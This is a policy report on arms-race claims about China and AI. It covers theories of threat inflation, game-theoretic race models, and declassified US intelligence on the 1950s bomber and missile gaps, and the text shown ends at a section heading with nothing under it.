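# Arms-race claims in AI policy and the fate of contrary assessments

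## What an arms-race claim says and how it reaches policy

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in its *2024 Report to Congress* that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects U.S. national security. The commission put the AGI program first among its 32 recommendations, and all twelve members voted for the report.

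The recommendation is based on an arms-race claim, which is a statement that a rival is striving to overtake one's own side in a military or strategic technology, offered as a reason for policy. American officials and politicians made such claims about Soviet bombers and then Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Now they and AI companies make them about China and AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists examples. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in the race. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

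In this report, a hawk is someone who favours a confrontational or competitive policy toward a rival, regardless of how good their evidence is. A sceptic is someone who doubts a particular claim about a rival's capability or intent. A person can be both without contradiction. For example, someone might doubt that Beijing is trying to build AGI and still want strict export controls (legal limits on selling or providing goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips and the tools that make them).

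### Four claims in one argument

The usual argument about China and AI runs together four claims:

1. Intent: the rival means to race.
2. Position: the rival is close behind, or already ahead.
3. Prize: the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals lastingly.
4. Policy: therefore the government should do some particular thing.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intent from public messages and successive revisions of rules. In October 2018, for example, Xi Jinping told a study session that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. That is decent evidence that China wants a leading AI industry but weak evidence that it wants AGI, which a government could ignore while spending heavily on factory robots and face recognition.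 The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), observes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In his view, the existing AGI race is mainly between American companies.

People disagree about how to measure position, even though they can test models and count chips. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission itself judged the two countries "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying from one to the next. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month lead in frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) can disappear quickly if the other side is better at putting AI to military use. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez,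 called the contest an "adoption competition" and noted that AI takes roughly 1% of the US defence budget, which is little for an arms race. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) divides the competition into two contests with different rules and stakes. On any of these views, "China is ahead" is neither true nor false until the speaker names the measure.

The claim about the prize is a forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay was reportedly read in US policy circles, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." No country has yet held a lead of that kind in AI, so the evidence has to come from theory and analogy. The favourite analogy is the Manhattan Project, which gave the United States a monopoly on the atomic bomb but also produced secrets for Soviet spies to steal. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published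 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the Soviet bomb would have come later if the United States had not rushed to build its own.

Someone could accept all of this and still reject the policy. The same premise about China has been used to justify a crash programme, tighter export controls, lighter regulation and bigger weapons budgets, and each of those needs its own evidence about its drawbacks and whether it would work. A policy based on a false claim about China's intent could also make the claim true. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. It would then be hard to tell whether the first warnings had been right.

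Evidence for one of these claims is often used to support another. An article in Air Force Times (2024) urges the Pentagon and Congress to pay for new systems faster in order to "win the military AI race", and argues that China is already ahead in many respects. Its evidence is that China's navy overtook America's in size between 2015 and 2020, and that US naval intelligence rates Chinese shipbuilding capacity very highly. The article connects this to other weapons by arguing that the fusion of civilian and military industry that builds the ships speeds up those weapons too. That is a reasonable point about manufacturing, but the size of a navy doesn't show how well Chinese targeting software works or how many units use it, and it has no bearing on AGI.

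A more careful version of the argument is meant to work without evidence about intent and position. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI programme, told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume "at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is. This is an argument from precaution. Let *p* be the chance that China gets to AGI first unless the United States acts, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of a programme that would prevent it. The programme is worth having when *pL* > *C*. If *L* is a thousand times *C*, a *p* of just over 0.1% is enough, and no realistic intelligence finding could push *p* low enough to matter. But the programme might provoke a dangerous race, with probability *q* and a loss of *H*. The condition then becomes *pL* > *C* + *qH*, and *H* may be about as large as *L*. Evidence about Chinese intent now matters again, because *p*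 and *q* both depend on that intent.

### Inflated, unsupported, false

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. A chapter on the subject from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses that it need not involve lying. A speaker can describe a worst case accurately but leave out how unlikely it is. For example, someone could warn beginners on a gentle New Hampshire slope with true stories of avalanches in the Rockies. The chapter concedes that inflation is hard to tell from prudent warning, especially when warning is the speaker's job. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes persuasion through fear as a long bipartisan tradition with rewards as well as risks.

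An underestimate is an assessment that puts a rival's capability or intent below what later proved true. Whether a claim is inflated depends instead on the evidence available when it was made, so a warning can be inflated when someone gives it and still prove correct ten years later.

An unsupported claim is not the same as a false one. The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared a German one, and they were wrong, since Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists nonetheless judges that they were right to press ahead, given how little they could know. A claim made without evidence can just as easily turn out to be true. A claim with no public evidence may also have secret evidence behind it. The China commission received classified briefings, and its report could carry a classified annex. The commission mentions briefings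 on topics including Hong Kong's security law and China's overhead surveillance. It does not mention any on AI, but it gives the topics only as examples.

Sincere error and deliberate exaggeration are harder still to separate. The Cato chapter argues that scholars blame misperception too readily, in part because its remedy, better analysis, threatens nobody important. That may be true, but a financial or institutional interest in a claim doesn't show that the speaker disbelieves it, since people are good at believing what suits them. To show that an exaggeration was deliberate, a historian needs some record of what the speaker knew, such as a private briefing that contradicts the public speech. A threat can also be both real and exaggerated. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, describes both the Soviet and Chinese threats this way in *The Bunker*.

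### From speaker to decision

An arms-race claim typically passes from a speaker to the press or a congressional hearing, then to an official, and finally into a decision. The AGI recommendation at least reached officials this way. On the day of its release, Anna Tong reported it for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, and Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told the agency that China was racing towards AGI. According to Axios, the commissioners were still taking the report to lawmakers and administration officials the following February. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay on the recommendation, describes the commission as well respected in Washington.

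Technology companies also press the race argument in hearings, newspaper advertisements and industry white papers, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism", which ties AI development to American values and America's place in the world, as one theme of the Senate's 2023–24 hearings on AI. In the House, a Republican member told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence."

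A contrary assessment could enter at each stage. A colleague might challenge the speaker's draft, a reporter might call a second expert, or a committee might invite a sceptical witness. The China commission heard 59 expert witnesses in 2024, so it had many opportunities to hear a contrary view. Whether such views are heard depends on who chooses the experts and how much time the experts get.

Officials also have intelligence estimates, which the public mostly lacks. An intelligence estimate is a judgement by government analysts, made under uncertainty, of what a rival has, intends or will have. The most authoritative kind in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint judgement of the intelligence agencies. Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* describes it as bringing together all the evidence the agencies have, secret or open. According to *Intelligence Estimates*,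 a 2011 Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, senior analysts first circulate terms of reference that fix the questions. One or more analysts then write a draft, and the agencies negotiate over the wording. The agency heads consider the result with the Director of National Intelligence, and it becomes the Director's official position. The estimate then goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees.

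On paper, doubters inside the government have a good deal of protection. An agency that disagrees may record a dissent, stating its own view in the text or a footnote. According to one CIA description of the Cold War procedure, even the armed services' intelligence chiefs, who then sat only as observers, were allowed the "usual footnote of dissent." Another CIA document states that agencies could also publish their own estimates and bring them to policymakers.

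The doubter's view can still go missing, most simply because nobody asks for it. NIEs usually begin with a request from senior policymakers, as the Belfer Center explains. Negotiation between agencies may also blur the answer. John McLaughlin, who had run the NIE process as a senior CIA official, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that this negotiation watered judgements down. Public summaries leave out more. A 2007 NIE on Iran judged with high confidence that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was keeping the option open. Anyone who repeats only one of those judgements is in effect reporting a different estimate, and the Congressional Research Service warns of this kind of "cherry picking".

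National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) cover foreign developments and do not compare foreign capabilities with American ones, so a senator could not learn from an NIE on Chinese AI alone which country was ahead. A similar problem arose in 1990, when intelligence assessments, none of them NIEs, predicted that a war with Iraq would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely on that basis, but the ground fighting was over in days. A former staff member later complained that the Senate Intelligence Committee had never received information on American forces, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft.

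Politicisation means distorting intelligence, or its presentation, to fit a policy already preferred. It can happen without any order from above. The Congressional Research Service describes a fear that agencies whose estimates become part of a public fight will stress whatever supports the administration, or avoid controversial subjects altogether. Ignoring an honest estimate after reading it, or deciding beforehand that it won't count, is not politicisation. Kuiken came close to deciding beforehand when he said that the United States shouldn't rely on the intelligence community to reveal one day that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. His advice makes sense as a guard against surprise, but it leaves little use for an estimate showing that China is further behind.

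### The charge and the opposite worry

The journalist Garrison Lovely responded to the commission's recommendation within about a day, in an essay titled "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race". He had searched the report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found none. He argued more broadly that Washington was repeating a pattern of amplifying the most hawkish voices, shutting out sceptics, and burying or ignoring contrary intelligence while claims without evidence drive policy. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has likened talk of an AI race to the bomber and missile gaps. He was still disputing the "AI arms race" narrative in July 2025, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*.

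Both claims are best treated as hypotheses. Some parts of Lovely's could be true and others false. Hawks might get more attention than sceptics even though sceptics testify freely, and officials can only have ignored contrary intelligence if it existed and reached them. Shanahan's comparison with the missile gap may not be close, because the missile gap was a claim about position that a count of Soviet missiles could settle, while satellite images cannot show an intention to build AGI.

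Many people in Washington think underestimating China is the greater danger. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios he would be concerned by an America "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead." The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, treats the contest between the two superpowers as real and barely controlled. Lt. Gen. S. Clinton Hinote, then the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategy, told The Washington Times (2021) that Chinese military capabilities kept exceeding US estimates, more consistently than those of any other country in recent history, including the Soviet Union. If that is right, the sceptics' habit of asking for proof first is risky. But Hinote's examples were hypersonic and nuclear weapons, and underestimates of those are not a direct measure of Chinese AI.

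## Theories of why alarming claims can beat accurate ones

Many political scientists think mature democracies should be hard to frighten with weak evidence. Anyone who wants a war or a crash weapons programme has to argue for it in public, where opponents, reporters and independent experts can check the facts. Voters have good reason to listen, because they would suffer from a mistake. Scholars call this process the marketplace of ideas. If it worked as they describe, inflated arms-race claims would usually fail.

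Alarming claims sometimes beat accurate ones, and scholars disagree about why. They argue most about the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Thrall's edited volume *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009) contrasts four schools of thought and reports no neat consensus on why the government's inflated claims worked. The five mechanisms below come from work on domestic politics, psychology and game theory. Several can operate at once, so evidence for one is rarely evidence against the others.

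### Control of the evidence

Kaufmann (2004) notes in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* that only the White House can see all of the government's intelligence, and that it can publish the analyses that support its policy and keep the others classified. In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the war, the Bush administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. Analysts who disagreed could leak, but they risked retaliation, and the press and public give a leak less weight than an official statement.

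Selective release can mislead people even if every estimate is honest. Suppose five agencies independently estimate how many missiles a rival has. Their estimates are unbiased, and their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 50 missiles. Over many such exercises, the average of the five estimates will be about right, but the highest will be too high by an average of about 1.16 standard deviations, or 58 missiles. If the rival has 200 missiles, an official who always quotes the highest estimate will give an average figure of 258. Consulting more agencies makes the error larger if the official still quotes the highest estimate. With ten agencies, the average excess is about 77 missiles.

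This calculation assumes that the agencies make separate mistakes. If they all rely on the same photographs, their estimates will be closer together and picking the highest will raise the figure less, although all five could then be wrong in the same direction. Picking the highest also works only on an audience that doesn't know about the other four estimates. A senator who knew that 258 was the highest of five could discount it, but secrecy keeps the other four hidden.

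Kaufmann thinks that control of intelligence was probably necessary for the Iraq war, but he names four other factors. A president has more authority on national security than any critic. The press, independent experts and the opposition party were weak checks. In a two-week sample of television network news, only 4% of the 393 sources were Americans expressing scepticism. The September 11 attacks had made people readier to believe in threats. Most experts had long agreed that the United States could contain Iraq as a threat to its neighbours, but the administration also changed the question to whether anyone could deter Saddam Hussein from attacking Americans directly. Many people with firm views on containment had none on this new question, so the old majority split. A dispute over how to regulate AI companies could shift in the same way if it became a dispute over how to beat China.

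Other scholars doubt this explanation. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor public fear after September 11 accounts for the Iraq case. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva accepts that the administration had a large advantage in information, but argues that a case for war also has to fit what the public already believes about threats and the use of force. Kaufmann admits that a single case can't show whether Iraq was typical. *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004) suggests it was not so unusual, since governments preparing the public for sacrifice have "a long tradition of overstatement."

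Kaufmann proposes comparing democracies with strong and weak executives. If alarming claims did equally well where leaders had little control over intelligence, that control would look much less important as an explanation. His explanation may also fit some claims about AI better than others. A government can keep its evidence about China's intentions secret, but outsiders can test a Chinese model once its developer releases it.

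### Groups that gain from alarm

Government secrecy doesn't explain why people outside government make alarming claims. In his 1991 book *Myths of Empire*, the political scientist Jack Snyder looked for an explanation in interest groups. A naval build-up greatly benefits admirals and shipyards but costs each taxpayer only a little. Shipyards therefore have good reason to pay for lobbyists and studies of the enemy fleet, and few taxpayers have enough at stake to read those studies.

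Snyder's main addition to this familiar point was that such groups trade support. Suppose a navy lobby and an army lobby each want a programme that would gain them 10 but cost the other lobby 3 and the public 20. Neither would back the other's programme on its merits, but if they agree to back both, each gains 7 and the public loses 40. The public will probably also hear about two threats, because each programme needs one to justify it. Snyder's best-known case is Germany before 1914, where landowners got grain tariffs that antagonised Russia while the navy and heavy industry got a fleet that antagonised Britain. The combined policy was more dangerous than what either group wanted. Leaders who repeat the justifications for long enough may also come to believe them.

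The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* applies similar reasoning to the United States. It argues that American power spreads the costs of an ambitious foreign policy thinly, so few groups organise against that policy. American power also concentrates the benefits among groups that promote themselves by inflating threats.

Snyder expected the problem to be worst in states where a few narrow groups shared power, such as imperial Germany and Japan. He expected democracies to do better because the taxpayers who lose can vote. According to Kaufmann, Snyder claimed only that democracies correct their errors quickly after bad experiences, not that they avoid them. Even that may be too hopeful, since a year after the invasion of Iraq, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

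The theory that concentrated interests drive the alarm would be in doubt if most alarming claims came from people with nothing to gain, or if equally well-organised groups, such as companies that want to sell to the rival, gained from playing the threat down. Lobbying records can help settle whether AI firms mostly gain or lose from talk of a race.

### Officials who expect blame

An official with no stake in any weapons programme may have a reason to overreact. Suppose that acting against a possible threat costs the country 15 and prevents a loss of 100 if the threat is real. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of a real threat is above 15%. But suppose the official gets 2 units of blame for wasting money on a threat that wasn't there and 100 for missing a real one. The official then minimises expected blame by acting whenever the chance is above about 2% (2 ÷ 102). Between 2% and 15%, the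 official acts even though the country would be better off waiting. If a hundred separate warnings each have a 5% chance of being right, acting on all of them costs 1,500 and prevents losses of about 500.

The official in this example may know that the chance is 5%. But 5% doesn't sound like a good reason to spend so much, so the official also has an incentive to make the threat sound more likely than it is.

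Elections may also favor alarming claims. *Global conflicts inflamed by election-seeking 'hawkish' politicians, study finds* (2022) describes research on long-running conflicts in which leaders propose tougher settlements than their citizens may want, to look capable of managing the conflict. It reports that even dovish leaders become tougher when they face re-election.

Alarming claims can beat accurate ones without anyone interfering with intelligence, but some leaders do press analysts to change an estimate. Joshua Rovner examined why they risk a scandal this way when they could ignore the estimate, first in his doctoral thesis, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008), and later in the book *Fixing the Facts* (2011). He argues that leaders do this when they need to sell a policy at home.

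Rovner's model has two necessary conditions. The leader must have committed publicly to a policy, so that retreat would be embarrassing, and there must be a "critical constituency", a domestic group that doubts the policy and has the power to defeat it or end the leader's career. This might be the voters, Congress, the leader's own party or a single-issue group. If the leader then suspects that the intelligence agencies disagree, ignoring them is no longer safe, because the doubters could use the agencies' dissent. The agencies' agreement, on the other hand, is very persuasive, because people assume that they know secrets.

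Leaders can pressure analysts directly, with threats and rewards, or indirectly, for example by repeating a question, which signals that the last answer was unwelcome. Rovner described the damage in *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). Estimates become more certain than the data allow, and agencies then become reluctant to revise them because changing a bold public statement means admitting a mistake. Leaders and analysts may also distrust each other for years, which leaves leaders relying more on instinct.

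Rovner tested the model on the Johnson, Nixon and Ford administrations and on the American and British governments before the Iraq war. He found that domestic politics explained their behaviour better than organisational or individual factors did, but the sample is small and made up of famous disputes. He treats both conditions as necessary, so a clear case of leaders pressing analysts on a subject that no powerful domestic group cared about would count against the model.

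In the model, the pressure need not be towards alarm. In 1967, when the Johnson administration wanted to show progress in Vietnam, the pressure was to count fewer enemy troops. The White House has publicly committed itself to winning an AI race, but that meets only one of Rovner's conditions.

### Biases that favour hawks

Alarming claims may beat accurate ones even when nobody has an interest in promoting them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in a 2007 magazine article, *Why Hawks Win*, and more fully in *Hawkish Biases* (2009), that ordinary errors of judgement give hawks an advantage. They listed the biases that psychologists had identified in recent decades and found that almost all favour suspicion and aggression in a conflict. A leader who hears advice from a hawk and a dove will therefore tend to find the hawk more convincing than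 an objective observer would.

One of these biases is the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and neglecting their circumstances. In one experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed the writers' real views. They tended to assume that the writers believed what they had written, even when told that the writers had not chosen their side. A leader who makes the same mistake will take a rival's build-up as proof of ambition and overlook the possibility that it is a response to the leader's own.

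Another bias, pseudo-certainty, is treating a conditional outcome as if its condition were already met. In one experiment, participants considered a game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with nothing. If it continued, they would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose beforehand. Most (74%) chose the sure $30. Overall, they were choosing between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and when researchers offered those odds directly, 58% preferred the $45. "If China gets AGI first, it will dominate us" has the same structure. Even if the statement is true, its importance depends on how likely China is to get there first, which people tend to forget.

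Other biases on the list make it harder to end a rivalry. People see their own concessions as losses, which they weigh more heavily than equal gains. They also value an offer less when a rival makes it. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

Kahneman and Renshon present the biases as hypotheses for historians to check against records of what leaders believed at the time. The experiments they rely on did not involve conflicts between states. They found "no deep reason" for the hawkish pattern and do not claim it is universal. They also point out that more suspicion of Hitler would have been welcome in the 1930s. Records showing that leaders usually judged their rivals too generously would count against the theory.

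People tend to overrate their own abilities and prospects, but this bias fits arms-race claims badly. Kahneman and Renshon count it as hawkish because overconfident leaders start more wars, yet a leader who overrates his own side should worry less about falling behind. Biases may therefore explain exaggerated claims about a rival's intent better than exaggerated claims about its position in the race.

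### A message that frightens both sides

A rival can hear alarming claims too. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, built a game to show what can happen next. Two countries, A and B, each choose a hawkish or a dovish action without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs to each country are:

| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Own country is hawkish | −*c* | *µ* − *c* |
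| Own country is dovish | −*d* | 0 |

Here *c* is a country's cost of being hawkish, which its rival doesn't know, *µ* is the gain from being hawkish towards a dovish rival, and *d* is the damage from being dovish towards a hawkish one. If the rival is hawkish with probability *p*, the country does better by being hawkish when *µ* − *c* + (*d* − *µ*)*p* is positive. If *d* is larger than *µ*, this expression rises with *p*, so each side has more reason to be hawkish the more it fears that the other will be. Economists call such actions strategic complements. A country with *c* below *µ* is always hawkish, and one with *c* above *d* is always dovish. A country in between is hawkish only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be hawkish.

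An extension of the model adds an agitator in country A who wants A to be hawkish, knows A's true costs, and can only make public statements. The agitator speaks out only if A is wavering, meaning that A would be dovish if left alone but hawkish if frightened. B understands this, so when it hears the agitator, it concludes that A is about to turn hawkish and turns hawkish too unless its costs are very high. A foresees this reaction and turns hawkish as well, even though the agitator's message contained no information about B's weapons.

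The effect can be large. In an example with *µ* = 1, *d* = 8 and each country's cost equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, both countries are dovish 44% of the time without the agitator and only 17% of the time with it. The agitator raises the probability that A is hawkish from 33% to 66%, and the probability that B is hawkish from 33% to 56%. Part of the damage occurs when the agitator stays silent. B then infers that A is not one of the waverers, who would have been dovish without an agitator, and becomes more suspicious. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both countries would be better off without the agitator, whatever their costs. But the countries can't easily agree to ignore the message, because each wants the other to be dovish whatever it plans to do itself, so their promises aren't credible.

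The result requires *d* to be larger than *µ*. If *µ* is larger, a country that expects aggression backs down, and a hawkish agitator has no influence. An agitator who doesn't know what A will do may also fail when tension is low, by making B hawkish while A stays dovish.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also made them take more risks, and being ahead made them take fewer. These results are consistent with strategic complements, but the researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, and governments may behave differently from participants in an experiment.

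### When alarm is the right response

Alarm is sometimes justified. In the example about blame, the country should wait if the chance of a threat is below 15%, but only because the loss from the threat would be 100. If the loss would be 10,000, acting is worthwhile at any chance above 0.15%, and an official who waits until the chance reaches 2% is too relaxed. Kuiken's precautionary argument about China works the same way.

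If a government is right to act on a hundred warnings that each have a 1% chance of being true, about 99 of them will still prove false. A list of past false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the people who heeded them were foolish.

But precaution is a reason to act on a small chance, and it doesn't justify calling the chance large. An official could say that China probably isn't racing to AGI but that the United States can't afford to be wrong. Kaufmann offers four signs that a speaker has moved from what he calls "ordinary conservatism" to threat inflation:

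- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- The speaker assumes the worst on many questions that have little to do with each other.
- Alarming evidence faces a lower standard than reassuring evidence.
- The argument is circular, as when hostile intentions prove that weapons exist and the weapons prove the intentions.

The error from assuming the worst about everything is easy to underestimate. If five unrelated worst cases each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 0.03%. It may be sensible to plan for any one of them, but not to present all five together as the actual situation.

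Precaution also applies to the response, since a race to AGI could itself end in catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* names three dangers: the United States might lose the race, the race might lead to war, and humans might lose control of the AI. A build-up can also be poorly matched to a country's security environment, which the political scientist Charles Glaser, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls "suboptimal arming". This risk may be higher with AI because, as the AI expert Missy Cummings has argued, advances are relatively easy to fake. A country that tried to match every reported breakthrough could spend a great deal pursuing capabilities that nobody has.

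### Reasons to play a threat down

The same incentives can produce underestimates. Suppose admitting a threat would mean abandoning a popular treaty or a claim of progress, so the official in the earlier example gets 30 units of blame for a false alarm instead of 2. The official will now wait until the chance of a real threat is above 23% (30 ÷ 130), although the country should act at 15%. An official who wants calm can also quote the lowest of five honest estimates, which is 58 missiles too low on average.

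Interest groups may also contribute. The Cato Institute chapter notes that reactions to new threats are often slow and that fears tend to outlast the dangers that caused them. One plausible reason is that budgets and careers depend on old threats, and no lobby has formed yet around new ones.

These theories therefore give good reason to expect claims to be distorted, but much less reason to expect them always to exaggerate, so Lt. Gen. Hinote's complaint that Chinese weapons kept exceeding American estimates doesn't refute them. Predicting which way a claim about Chinese AI will err requires knowing who stands to lose by admitting the truth.

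### When accurate information raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an AI race in which accurate information, which seems an obvious remedy for inflated claims, makes disaster more likely. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, a measure of how much skill matters, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At *e* = 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

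With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

- If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, it is zero.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it is 1/3.
- If both teams know both capabilities, it is 5/12.

Teams that know nothing have little to gain from cutting corners, because skill will probably decide the race, but a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. When everything is public, the leading team's safety level is limited by its lead and equals the size of that lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more means none.

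When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if both capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%, but governments that spy on each other are unlikely to stay ignorant.

The public case also shows that the danger comes from learning that the race is close. A leader that learns its rival is far behind can be careful and still win, so an accurate estimate of a large lead would make the world safer. Armstrong and colleagues do not include false reports in their model, but their rule for the leading team suggests that, with *e* = 1, a leader that was really 1.5 ahead but believed it was only 0.1 ahead would accept a 90% chance of disaster when it had no need to accept any.

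## What declassified files show about the bomber and missile gaps

In early 1957 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. They later estimated the actual number at about 135. In February 1960 they forecast that it would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on launchers by mid-1961, but it had four. Politicians and journalists called the supposed Soviet leads in these weapons the bomber gap and the missile gap. The US government has since declassified many of the estimates, so anyone can check how the analysts reached their numbers and which agencies objected.

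### From ten aircraft to 800

The Bison, a Soviet jet bomber that looked comparable to the American B-52, first appeared at a Moscow parade in 1954. At an air display in 1955, observers thought they saw at least 20 Bisons, but they were probably seeing the same ten circle the reviewing stand in different formations. Those ten may have been the only Bisons in existence. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history that reprints many of the estimates, 20 aircraft in the air implied a fleet of up to 40, because an air force never has all its aircraft ready to fly. In July 1955 the Soviet Union also showed its first three Bears, long-range turboprop bombers.

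A 1954 estimate, made before the display, had projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 the agencies projected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears for the same date. In early 1957 they raised the forecast to 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. Yet in both later estimates they believed the same number were in service, 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in January 1956 and again that October.

The agencies projected the hundreds of extra bombers largely from what they thought Soviet leaders would need. According to the foreword to the March 1956 estimate, Soviet leaders would want to be able to attack American nuclear forces, could not yet rely on missiles to do it, and would therefore put a substantial effort into building bombers. The agencies warned that they could not predict the 1959 fleet with confidence and that Moscow might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

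The Army's intelligence chief objected to the 1957 forecast in a footnote. To get from 40 Bison bombers to 500, Soviet factories would have to add more than ten a month, but the evidence showed two or three a month, a rate that had hardly changed for some time. At three a month, the Soviet Union would have had about 175 by mid-1960, close to the bottom of the Army's proposed range of 180 to 500.

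The U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The agencies still raised their forecast after the flights began. The CIA history credits the eventual correction to better analysis as well as to new sources, including the U-2. By 1958 analysts were reasonably confident that only one factory, in Moscow, was making Bisons. Its output had peaked at three or four a month in the summer of 1957 and then fallen. They estimated total production at about 85 Bisons and 50 to 60 Bears. In August 1960, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* put the number of heavy bombers and tankers at 135, about a sixth of the 1957 forecast.

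*Are you really in a race?*, an essay about mistaken arms races, treats the United States' buildup to more than 2,500 bombers during the same period as a response to the error. Some of it probably was, but the B-47 jet, which made up much of that fleet, entered service before the 1955 display.

### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

In March 1957 the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, but they believed that it was and that it could have one ready for use in 1960 or 1961. They also judged that it could put a satellite into orbit in 1957.

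The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Analysts had considered a satellite launch possible, but the public had not expected one. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes the launch as a psychological shock to Americans.

A month later President Eisenhower received the Gaither Report, named after H. Rowan Gaither, the first chairman of the panel that wrote it. Eisenhower had asked the panel to study how to protect civilians in a nuclear attack, but its members widened the study to the whole nuclear balance. They warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. They recommended fallout shelters across the country and an increase in the planned American ICBM force from 80 to 600. Eisenhower turned down the shelter programme and refused to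 release the report, but The Washington Post published an account of it in December.

That same month the agencies brought their own date forward by about two years. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast a first force of up to ten prototype missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The agencies had detected only four launches from the new Soviet test range, two of which had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought that the other two had also been tests for the satellite programme and that ICBM tests had not begun. The majority replied that the difference mattered little, since early tests of either kind would prove the same engines.

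Soviet forces put their first ICBM launchers into service in mid-1960, which the March estimate had considered possible. The agencies' estimates of both bombers and missiles were therefore more accurate before the public scare than after it. Although Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet rockets were powerful, it gave little indication of how many missiles Moscow would deploy.

The December estimate also said that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs two or three years after the first ten. The agencies had chosen 500 arbitrarily, as their definition of a "substantial" force. In August 1958 they repeated the figure and explained in a footnote that it measured Soviet capacity, not what Moscow would probably build. Anyone who missed the footnote could easily take 500 for a forecast. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst of nuclear war, remembered the secret estimates of that summer as predicting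 several hundred Soviet ICBMs "almost certainly by 1960-61".

### The estimates from 1957 to 1961

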